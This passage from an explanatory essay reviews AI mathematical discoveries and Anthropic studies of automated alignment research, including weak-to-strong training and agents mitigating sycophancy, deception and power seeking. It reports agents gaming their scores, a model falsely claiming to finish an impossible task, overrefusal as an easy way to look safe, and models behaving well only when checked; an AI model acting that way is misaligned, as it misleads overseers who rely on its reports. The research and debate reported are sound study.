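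Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) summarises the outcome as rediscovering most of the best known constructions and improving several, which is too vague to give a second pair of rates. One of its two examples of an improvement seems wrong, because it is an optimal arrangement of tiles for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem whose setters already knew the answer. The other, new bounds for a version of the Kakeya problem, is a better example of an improvement.

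The rates also leave out the work people did beforehand. Georgiev and colleagues emphasise that AlphaEvolve often needs less preparation than other methods. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would guide it towards valid solutions. The amount of preparation probably varies a lot between problems, but where it takes months, people do part of the discovery themselves by working out what to reward.

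### From olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where every problem has a known answer. New results followed within a year. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but the model showed that it can grow faster than he thought.

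On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with far-reaching consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

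Scores on problems with known answers gave some indication that systems would go on to find new results. Systems first got good at olympiad problems, and in February 2026 they solved over half of First Proof's research questions, whose answers were known but unpublished. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compared the olympiad results to starting an ambitious college mathematics course and the First Proof results to finishing graduate school. Taking that comparison seriously in April would have made what happened in May less surprising.

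But the scores didn't show how soon the major results would come, or how many there would be. Before those results, Scientific American said AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems, though it called language models unrivalled at searching the mathematical literature. AI's low success rate on open problems was no better a forecast. After OpenAI announced ten new results in August, a comment at Understanding AI noted that AI had solved only 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's collection of open problems, mostly the less interesting ones. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved less than four months later.

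Nobody can directly compare the two kinds of score for the most successful models, because companies kept the models internal and didn't publish matching rediscovery tests. The near-perfect score on unpublished physics problems with known answers might have predicted the ten results, but it came out in October, after an internal version of Astra had produced them in August.

*OpenFrontiers* tests the same agents, though not the internal models, on 40 recently settled problems and 10 open ones. The best agent solved 7 of the settled problems without web access. No agent solved any of the open problems without finding a published solution. This doesn't show that the open problems were harder, because an agent with the same 7 in 40 chance of solving each one would fail on all ten about 15% of the time.

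The agents also succeeded mostly on a few easy problems. Across all the runs without access to recent solutions, 44 of the 53 successes were on the same three problems, which people had solved with short constructions. With access to the live web, the best agent's total rose to 27 out of 40, but in 167 of the 181 successful attempts across all the agents, the agent had fetched a source containing the solution.

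A failure to rediscover a result can be misleading. A Google DeepMind system had solved Erdős problem 152, then an open problem, by April 2026. The agents in OpenFrontiers failed in all 28 attempts at it without access to the solution, but succeeded in 11 of 14 with the live web. Someone who had only the 28 failures might have wrongly concluded that the problem was beyond AI. AI had supplied the key mathematics for half of the 110 recently solved problems in the wider collection, so rediscovery tests in mathematics now partly measure whether one AI system can repeat another's discovery.

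### Successes without a denominator

The evidence shows that systems can make new discoveries, including important ones in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the early results of 2026 an "existence proof". But a list of successes can't show how often a system succeeds without the number of attempts. The seven discoveries Langley lists came from published papers, and journals have little reason to publish a program's failures.

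The same problem affected OpenAI's ten results in August. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving. The commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1–5%.

In October, OpenAI released 372 more results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that it had posed about 4,000 major open problems to the model. The release therefore gives some actual rates:

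| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problem fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a complete computer-checked proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Even these figures depend on the choice of problems. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. A system is very unlikely to become five times worse at mathematics in a few weeks, so the later list was probably harder or less carefully selected.

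Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model attempted almost 11 problems for every result, so if each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, including the failures would make the cost per result nearly 11 times higher.

djbinder's count has a denominator, but it is the number of famous problems, not the number of attempts. Several companies and many mathematicians were working on these problems, and nobody knows how often they tried each one. If 50 systems attempted a problem and one solved it, the problem would count as resolved although 98% of the systems had failed. The count describes how fast mathematics is moving, which is a different matter from what one agent is likely to do with one question.

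It can also be hard to decide how much credit for a discovery belongs to people and how much to the AI. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of the 372 results came from a single agent and a single prompt, so people contributed much less during the run than they had to the older discoveries. Other cases mix human and AI work. For example, Epoch AI declined to list one problem as solved by AI because a member of the team that solved it thought separating the human and AI reasoning would be "practically impossible".

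### Why failures are cheap in mathematics

A success rate of 9% is enough to transform mathematics because proof-checking programs can reject the other 91%. Some results are quick to check even without such a program. Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July 2026. Others had verified it by the time mathematicians in London woke up the next day, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

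Checking isn't perfect. Within days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. A program can also verify a proof of the wrong statement. *OpenFrontiers* warns that if its checkers accept a proof of an open problem, the cause is more likely an error in translating the problem into code than a discovery, so people have to review the statement before claiming one. Once they have established that the statement is right, the rest of the check is mechanical.

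Mathematicians also have many questions precise enough to check in this way, though someone usually had to make them precise. Erdős left some of his problems ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine describes how Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. OpenFrontiers collected 12,151 records of research problems from many fields. Of these, 11,349 are in mathematics and only 70 are in machine learning, the field closest to most alignment research. OpenFrontiers drew heavily on mathematical sources, so the count exaggerates the difference, but it would be hard to find 4,000 alignment questions to give a model, let alone 4,000 with an agreed test for a correct answer.

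After an alignment experiment, such as a test of honesty, people still have to judge what it measured and whether the result will hold for a different model. A mathematical proof settles its question permanently, even if few people understand it yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who came to understand the ideas in the 372 papers could do all sorts of new things with them. In alignment, understanding why a method works is often also part of the evidence that it will keep working.

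Suppose an agent attempted 4,000 alignment questions, wrote up a confident answer to each, and got 372 right, the same rate as OpenAI's model in October. If reviewers accepted all the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, they would accept 372 right answers and 363 wrong ones, so almost half of the accepted findings would be false. The agent would have made hundreds of discoveries, but nobody could safely rely on any one of them without further checks.

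## What have automated alignment researchers found where no answer was known?

Automated alignment researchers have so far found training methods that score better than the ones people had tried. The clearest evidence comes from two studies that Anthropic published in April and August 2026. In both, nobody knew which method would work best, but people had already decided how to score the methods, so a program could score every attempt. Researchers disagree about what this success means for alignment questions whose answers no program can score.

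### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than humans, using human judgements that are sometimes wrong. Weak-to-strong supervision is a way to study this problem with today's models. A small language model stands in for the people and labels some examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. The larger model might learn to copy the smaller model's mistakes. But it may do better than the smaller model if it already has the necessary abilities and can learn from the labels what the task is.

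Wen and colleagues had agents look for better ways of doing this training. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, and the main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. The team measured each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy here is the student's accuracy after training on the correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

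Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their code and findings, and reached 0.97. Their work took about 800 hours of agent time and cost roughly $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The two people were adjusting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent their own. The agents could also have as many attempts scored as they liked, so the 0.97 is the highest of many scores and is probably partly due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large, though, and the best method also did well on new subjects.

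People also gave each agent a vague suggestion at the start, such as trying interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. In a second run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic, they still scored almost three times as high as the two people, which would be a little under 0.7. The short suggestions therefore made a substantial difference to the final score.

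### One method, step by step

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It treats the weak teacher as a witness who is more reliable about some things than others:

1. Before any training, the program asks the strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and presenting the replies in both orders. The average answer is the strong model's initial opinion, and the spread shows how steady that opinion is.
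2. For each example, the program notes how confident the teacher was and whether the strong model agreed.
3. It uses these clues to estimate how often the teacher is wrong about examples of that kind. It has no correct labels to check against, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
4. It combines the teacher's label with the strong model's opinion, using Bayes' theorem, to get the probability that the first reply is better.
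5. It trains the strong model on these probabilities, uses the trained model's opinions to improve the estimates, and then does the same again.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right on 80% of such examples, the probability that A is better falls to 37%. If the teacher is right only half the time, its label carries no information and the probability stays at 70%. The student therefore relies on the teacher where the teacher is probably right, and on its own estimate elsewhere.

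The "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical technique that the agents applied to a new problem. Wen and colleagues call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple, but describe a few as "alien". Their example is Overlap Density (PGR 0.75), which trains the student on only half of the examples, chosen largely by how well each label fits the strong model's internal representation of the data. Even this idea may have had a published starting point, since Changho Shin and colleagues used the term "overlap density" in a 2024 paper about why weak-to-strong training works.

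### What happened on other data and models

The agents had developed their methods on chatbot replies, so the team tested the two best on judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice the score of the human-tuned methods. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgments from before training, which were much worse for code.

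The team also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method needs the untrained model to have fairly clear preferences in step 1, and this model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The team tried only one simple way of eliciting them, so a better one might have worked. Anthropic's summary calls EM Posterior the agents' most effective method, but other methods had scored well above its 0.78, and nobody has reported trying those at the same scale.

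The study also depended on known answers, because calculating a PGR requires the correct label for every test example. The agents couldn't see those labels, and the methods weren't supposed to use them, but the agents used scores based on them to decide which methods to keep and improve. People training a system much more capable than themselves would have no such labels. They could use a method the agents had already found, but they couldn't repeat the search on their own system or measure whether the method had worked.

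### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

The August study covered more failures. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception and power seeking. On each public test of a failure, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

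A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed 25% of the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the tests, which falls to zero if the score on even one test doesn't improve.

Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The team also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The leading methods improved the audit results for almost every failure, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

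The methods reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. For example, the best method for sycophancy closed about 26% of the gap. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the version of the study with full appendices, also compares methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The table shows those methods' audit ratings for two failures, where lower is safer.

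| Method | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning methods beat the mid-ranked ones on the public tests but did little or no better in the audits. Four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the benefit levels off or just grows slowly. Still, a team that looked only at the public tests would probably have overestimated how much the later improvements helped.

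The results were much worse when the agents had only one test to work with. One team of agents closed 70.9% of the gap on a single test of whether a model obeys hidden instructions. On two other tests of the same failure, its winning method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Three teams working on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) also improved on the one test they could see but gained almost nothing on the others. The agents' success therefore depended on people knowing the failure well enough to supply several different tests of it.

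People also had to anticipate side effects. In a week-long run on a larger model, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had added a check for this beforehand because refusing more is the easiest way to look safe. The best method that passed the checks scored 21.6, less than half as much.

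The checks in the main runs were looser. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so every method passed. But all ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance, so the methods probably made the models slightly worse at following instructions.

Agents in both studies sometimes tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of the ways their agents did this. Chen and colleagues flagged 2.4% of the methods for cheating and included none of these in their reported results. The true rate may be higher, because a monitor counts only the cheating it detects.

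Chen and colleagues finished with a trial on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This result is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but the agent chose its data using the same kind of audit, and the audit covered only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

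### Agents against 28 researchers

To compare the agents with humans, the team recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the human idea.

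This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. The researchers submitted written plans and couldn't revise them after seeing a result, whereas the agents scored roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. For three of the seven failures, no human plan both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that result would normally change something and try again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct. They see it as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in quantities people can't match, at about $4 an hour for the model versus the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

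The team also compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they didn't, and both groups did about equally well. The agents may not have needed the help, or one more idea may not have added much to the survey of human research that both groups had read. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because after about 20 methods, their methods were no more varied than those of agents that had all started from the same idea.

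### Mostly familiar methods

The agents usually settled on an approach that was already prominent in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an intervention published in 2023 and trained the model on its own answers that didn't give in to the user. On power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, another established technique.

On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to a plain question. The agent also included pairs of texts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. Agents in the tests by Wang and colleagues often left out careful controls of this kind.

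Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents could be more original by adding a novelty filter and repeating the search on two failures, sycophancy and power seeking. An agent could try a method only if a language model with web search scored it above 60 out of 100 for how much it would surprise a researcher. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The best human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively.

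The scores were almost certain to rise a lot, because the agents could resubmit until the filter accepted something, and a similar judge gave the final scores. Language models can also mistake an old idea in new words for a new one. The methods' performance is more informative. On the public tests, the more novel methods did as well as the ordinary ones or better. In the audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. Two cases are too few to show whether novelty helps in general, but the power-seeking result suggests that the agents' usual preference for familiar methods sometimes made them miss better ones.

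### The errors that people would miss

Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can improve a score. They cite the April study as an example of what agents can do early in automation, while people still choose the targets and judge what the results mean. They worry about handing those judgements to agents as well. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps establish whether the next is safe, and somebody eventually has to turn a large body of research into a single estimate of the danger. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every agent is trying to help.

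They give several reasons why an agent's mistakes might be harder to catch than a human researcher's. If developers train an agent on human approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so those that remain are mostly ones that people miss. An agent may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. Later on, agents may rely on concepts that people can't follow at all.

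Agents trained on tasks that people can mark may not carry the skill over to tasks that people can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. People can't reliably mark such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent could learn to predict their results perfectly and still design a bad experiment. People also couldn't measure how well the skill had carried over, because that would require marking the designs.

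The August study contains a mild version of this problem. When agents worked with a single test, their methods looked excellent on it but didn't carry over to other tests of the same failure. The researchers found this out because they had those other tests. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with questions for which people have no further test they can trust. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that a lack of tasks with safe feedback on results could make alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research.

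Nobody knows how often agents would make such errors, but Bowkis and colleagues cite some related evidence. In one test, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. However, the testers could count those false reports only because they knew the task was impossible. As Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, human alignment research also contains undetected errors, so the practical question is whether agents would make the problem worse. There are plausible reasons to expect that they would, but no one has measured this yet.

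### Starting with the work that people can check

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about the transition, pointing out that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science. Its results may need interpretation, but a wrong interpretation usually makes predictions that someone can test, and people have a fairly good record of judging this kind of work. Their record is much worse for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, where they can only think and argue about whether a claim is right. Some alignment work is conceptual, including arguments about how a future system might become dangerous.

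Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could take questions that experts can already answer, have one AI argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and see which answer a judge with no knowledge of the subject chooses. Agents could run thousands of these experiments to learn which forms of debate help the judge choose correctly and which merely reward the more persuasive side. If a method worked reliably across many subjects, people would have some reason to use it on questions nobody has answered.

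The same approach could test how skills carry over. Researchers might train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. A consistent pattern would be evidence about how the model would do on problems too hard for them to check. Carlsmith warns that this fails if the model deliberately behaves well on the problems it knows people can check.

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its April study partly because one checkable success there could help with a great deal of work that can't be checked. If agents found a training method that worked in general, people could use it to train the agents themselves on vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project, with imperfect human judgements as the weak teacher.

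The evidence so far is mixed on whether the methods are general enough to use where no answer is known, and EM Posterior shows how one of them could go wrong. It corrects the teacher's mistakes when the strong model's own prediction is better. But a strong model that has learned from human writing may make some of the same mistakes as people. Suppose it gives a wrong answer a 70% chance of being right, and a teacher that is right 80% of the time picks the same answer. The method then raises the probability to 90%, so the student trains on the shared mistake with more confidence. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of systematic error.

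The same issue came up in a 2025 debate over *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post by the safety researcher Joshua Clymer. Clymer proposes handing research over to agents once they are more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. To test capability, developers could leave the machine-learning and safety research of 2024 and 2025 out of a model's training text, then see whether agents reach many of the same results faster than people did. This would be expensive, so Clymer expects developers to run only a few such tests. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish than capability, and doesn't treat a successful rediscovery as sufficient evidence of it.

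In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asks how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. He imagines a foundation that wants an AI to tell it when its forecasts are groundless, but whose judges always give the prize to the most reassuring essay. An AI trained on those decisions would learn to reassure. Clymer replies that developers should train agents mainly on tasks with objectively correct answers, not on what people want to hear, and that each generation could then build a slightly more capable one in much the same way. Another commenter points out that this still depends on good performance on checkable tasks carrying over to uncheckable ones.

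Later in the discussion, one commenter suggests reserving some tests for checking only. Developers would never train a model on these tests, and if a model failed one, they would train a new model by a different method. Chen and colleagues did something similar by keeping the audits out of the main search, which let them see that the last gains on the leaderboard reflected little real improvement. But the precaution gets weaker each time developers use the test to choose between methods, and it helps only if the test measures the right thing.

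### Using questions that people have since settled

Both sides want to test agents on research completed after the agents' knowledge cutoffs. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the records of a real project up to some point, including meeting notes, half-finished code and early results, and comparing how it continues the project with how people do. This would test the agent's decisions along the way, such as which surprising result to pursue, as well as whether it reaches the right conclusion.

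Another proposal, from Carlsmith, would test the people as well as the agent. Testers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training text, then ask physicists from other fields to reach those results with the model's help. The physicists couldn't judge the work unaided, much as people may be unable to judge future alignment research, but string theorists would know the answers. The testers could count how often the physicists accepted a convincing but wrong result, and see which ways of checking the model's work made this less likely.

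For alignment, the most useful test questions might be those on which researchers first accepted a wrong answer. In recent work on subliminal learning, for example, Station's agents and human researchers both misread the effect of a training setting. A tester could give the June 2026 paper to an agent whose training text ended before the correction, and ask how likely the paper's conclusion was to hold up and which experiment would best test it. An agent that suggested tuning the learning rate separately for each rank would have spotted an error that experts had missed. If the agent instead praised the paper and proposed extending it, it would have accepted the error, which an automated alignment researcher must not do. Few such cases exist because the field is young, and they include only errors that somebody eventually noticed.
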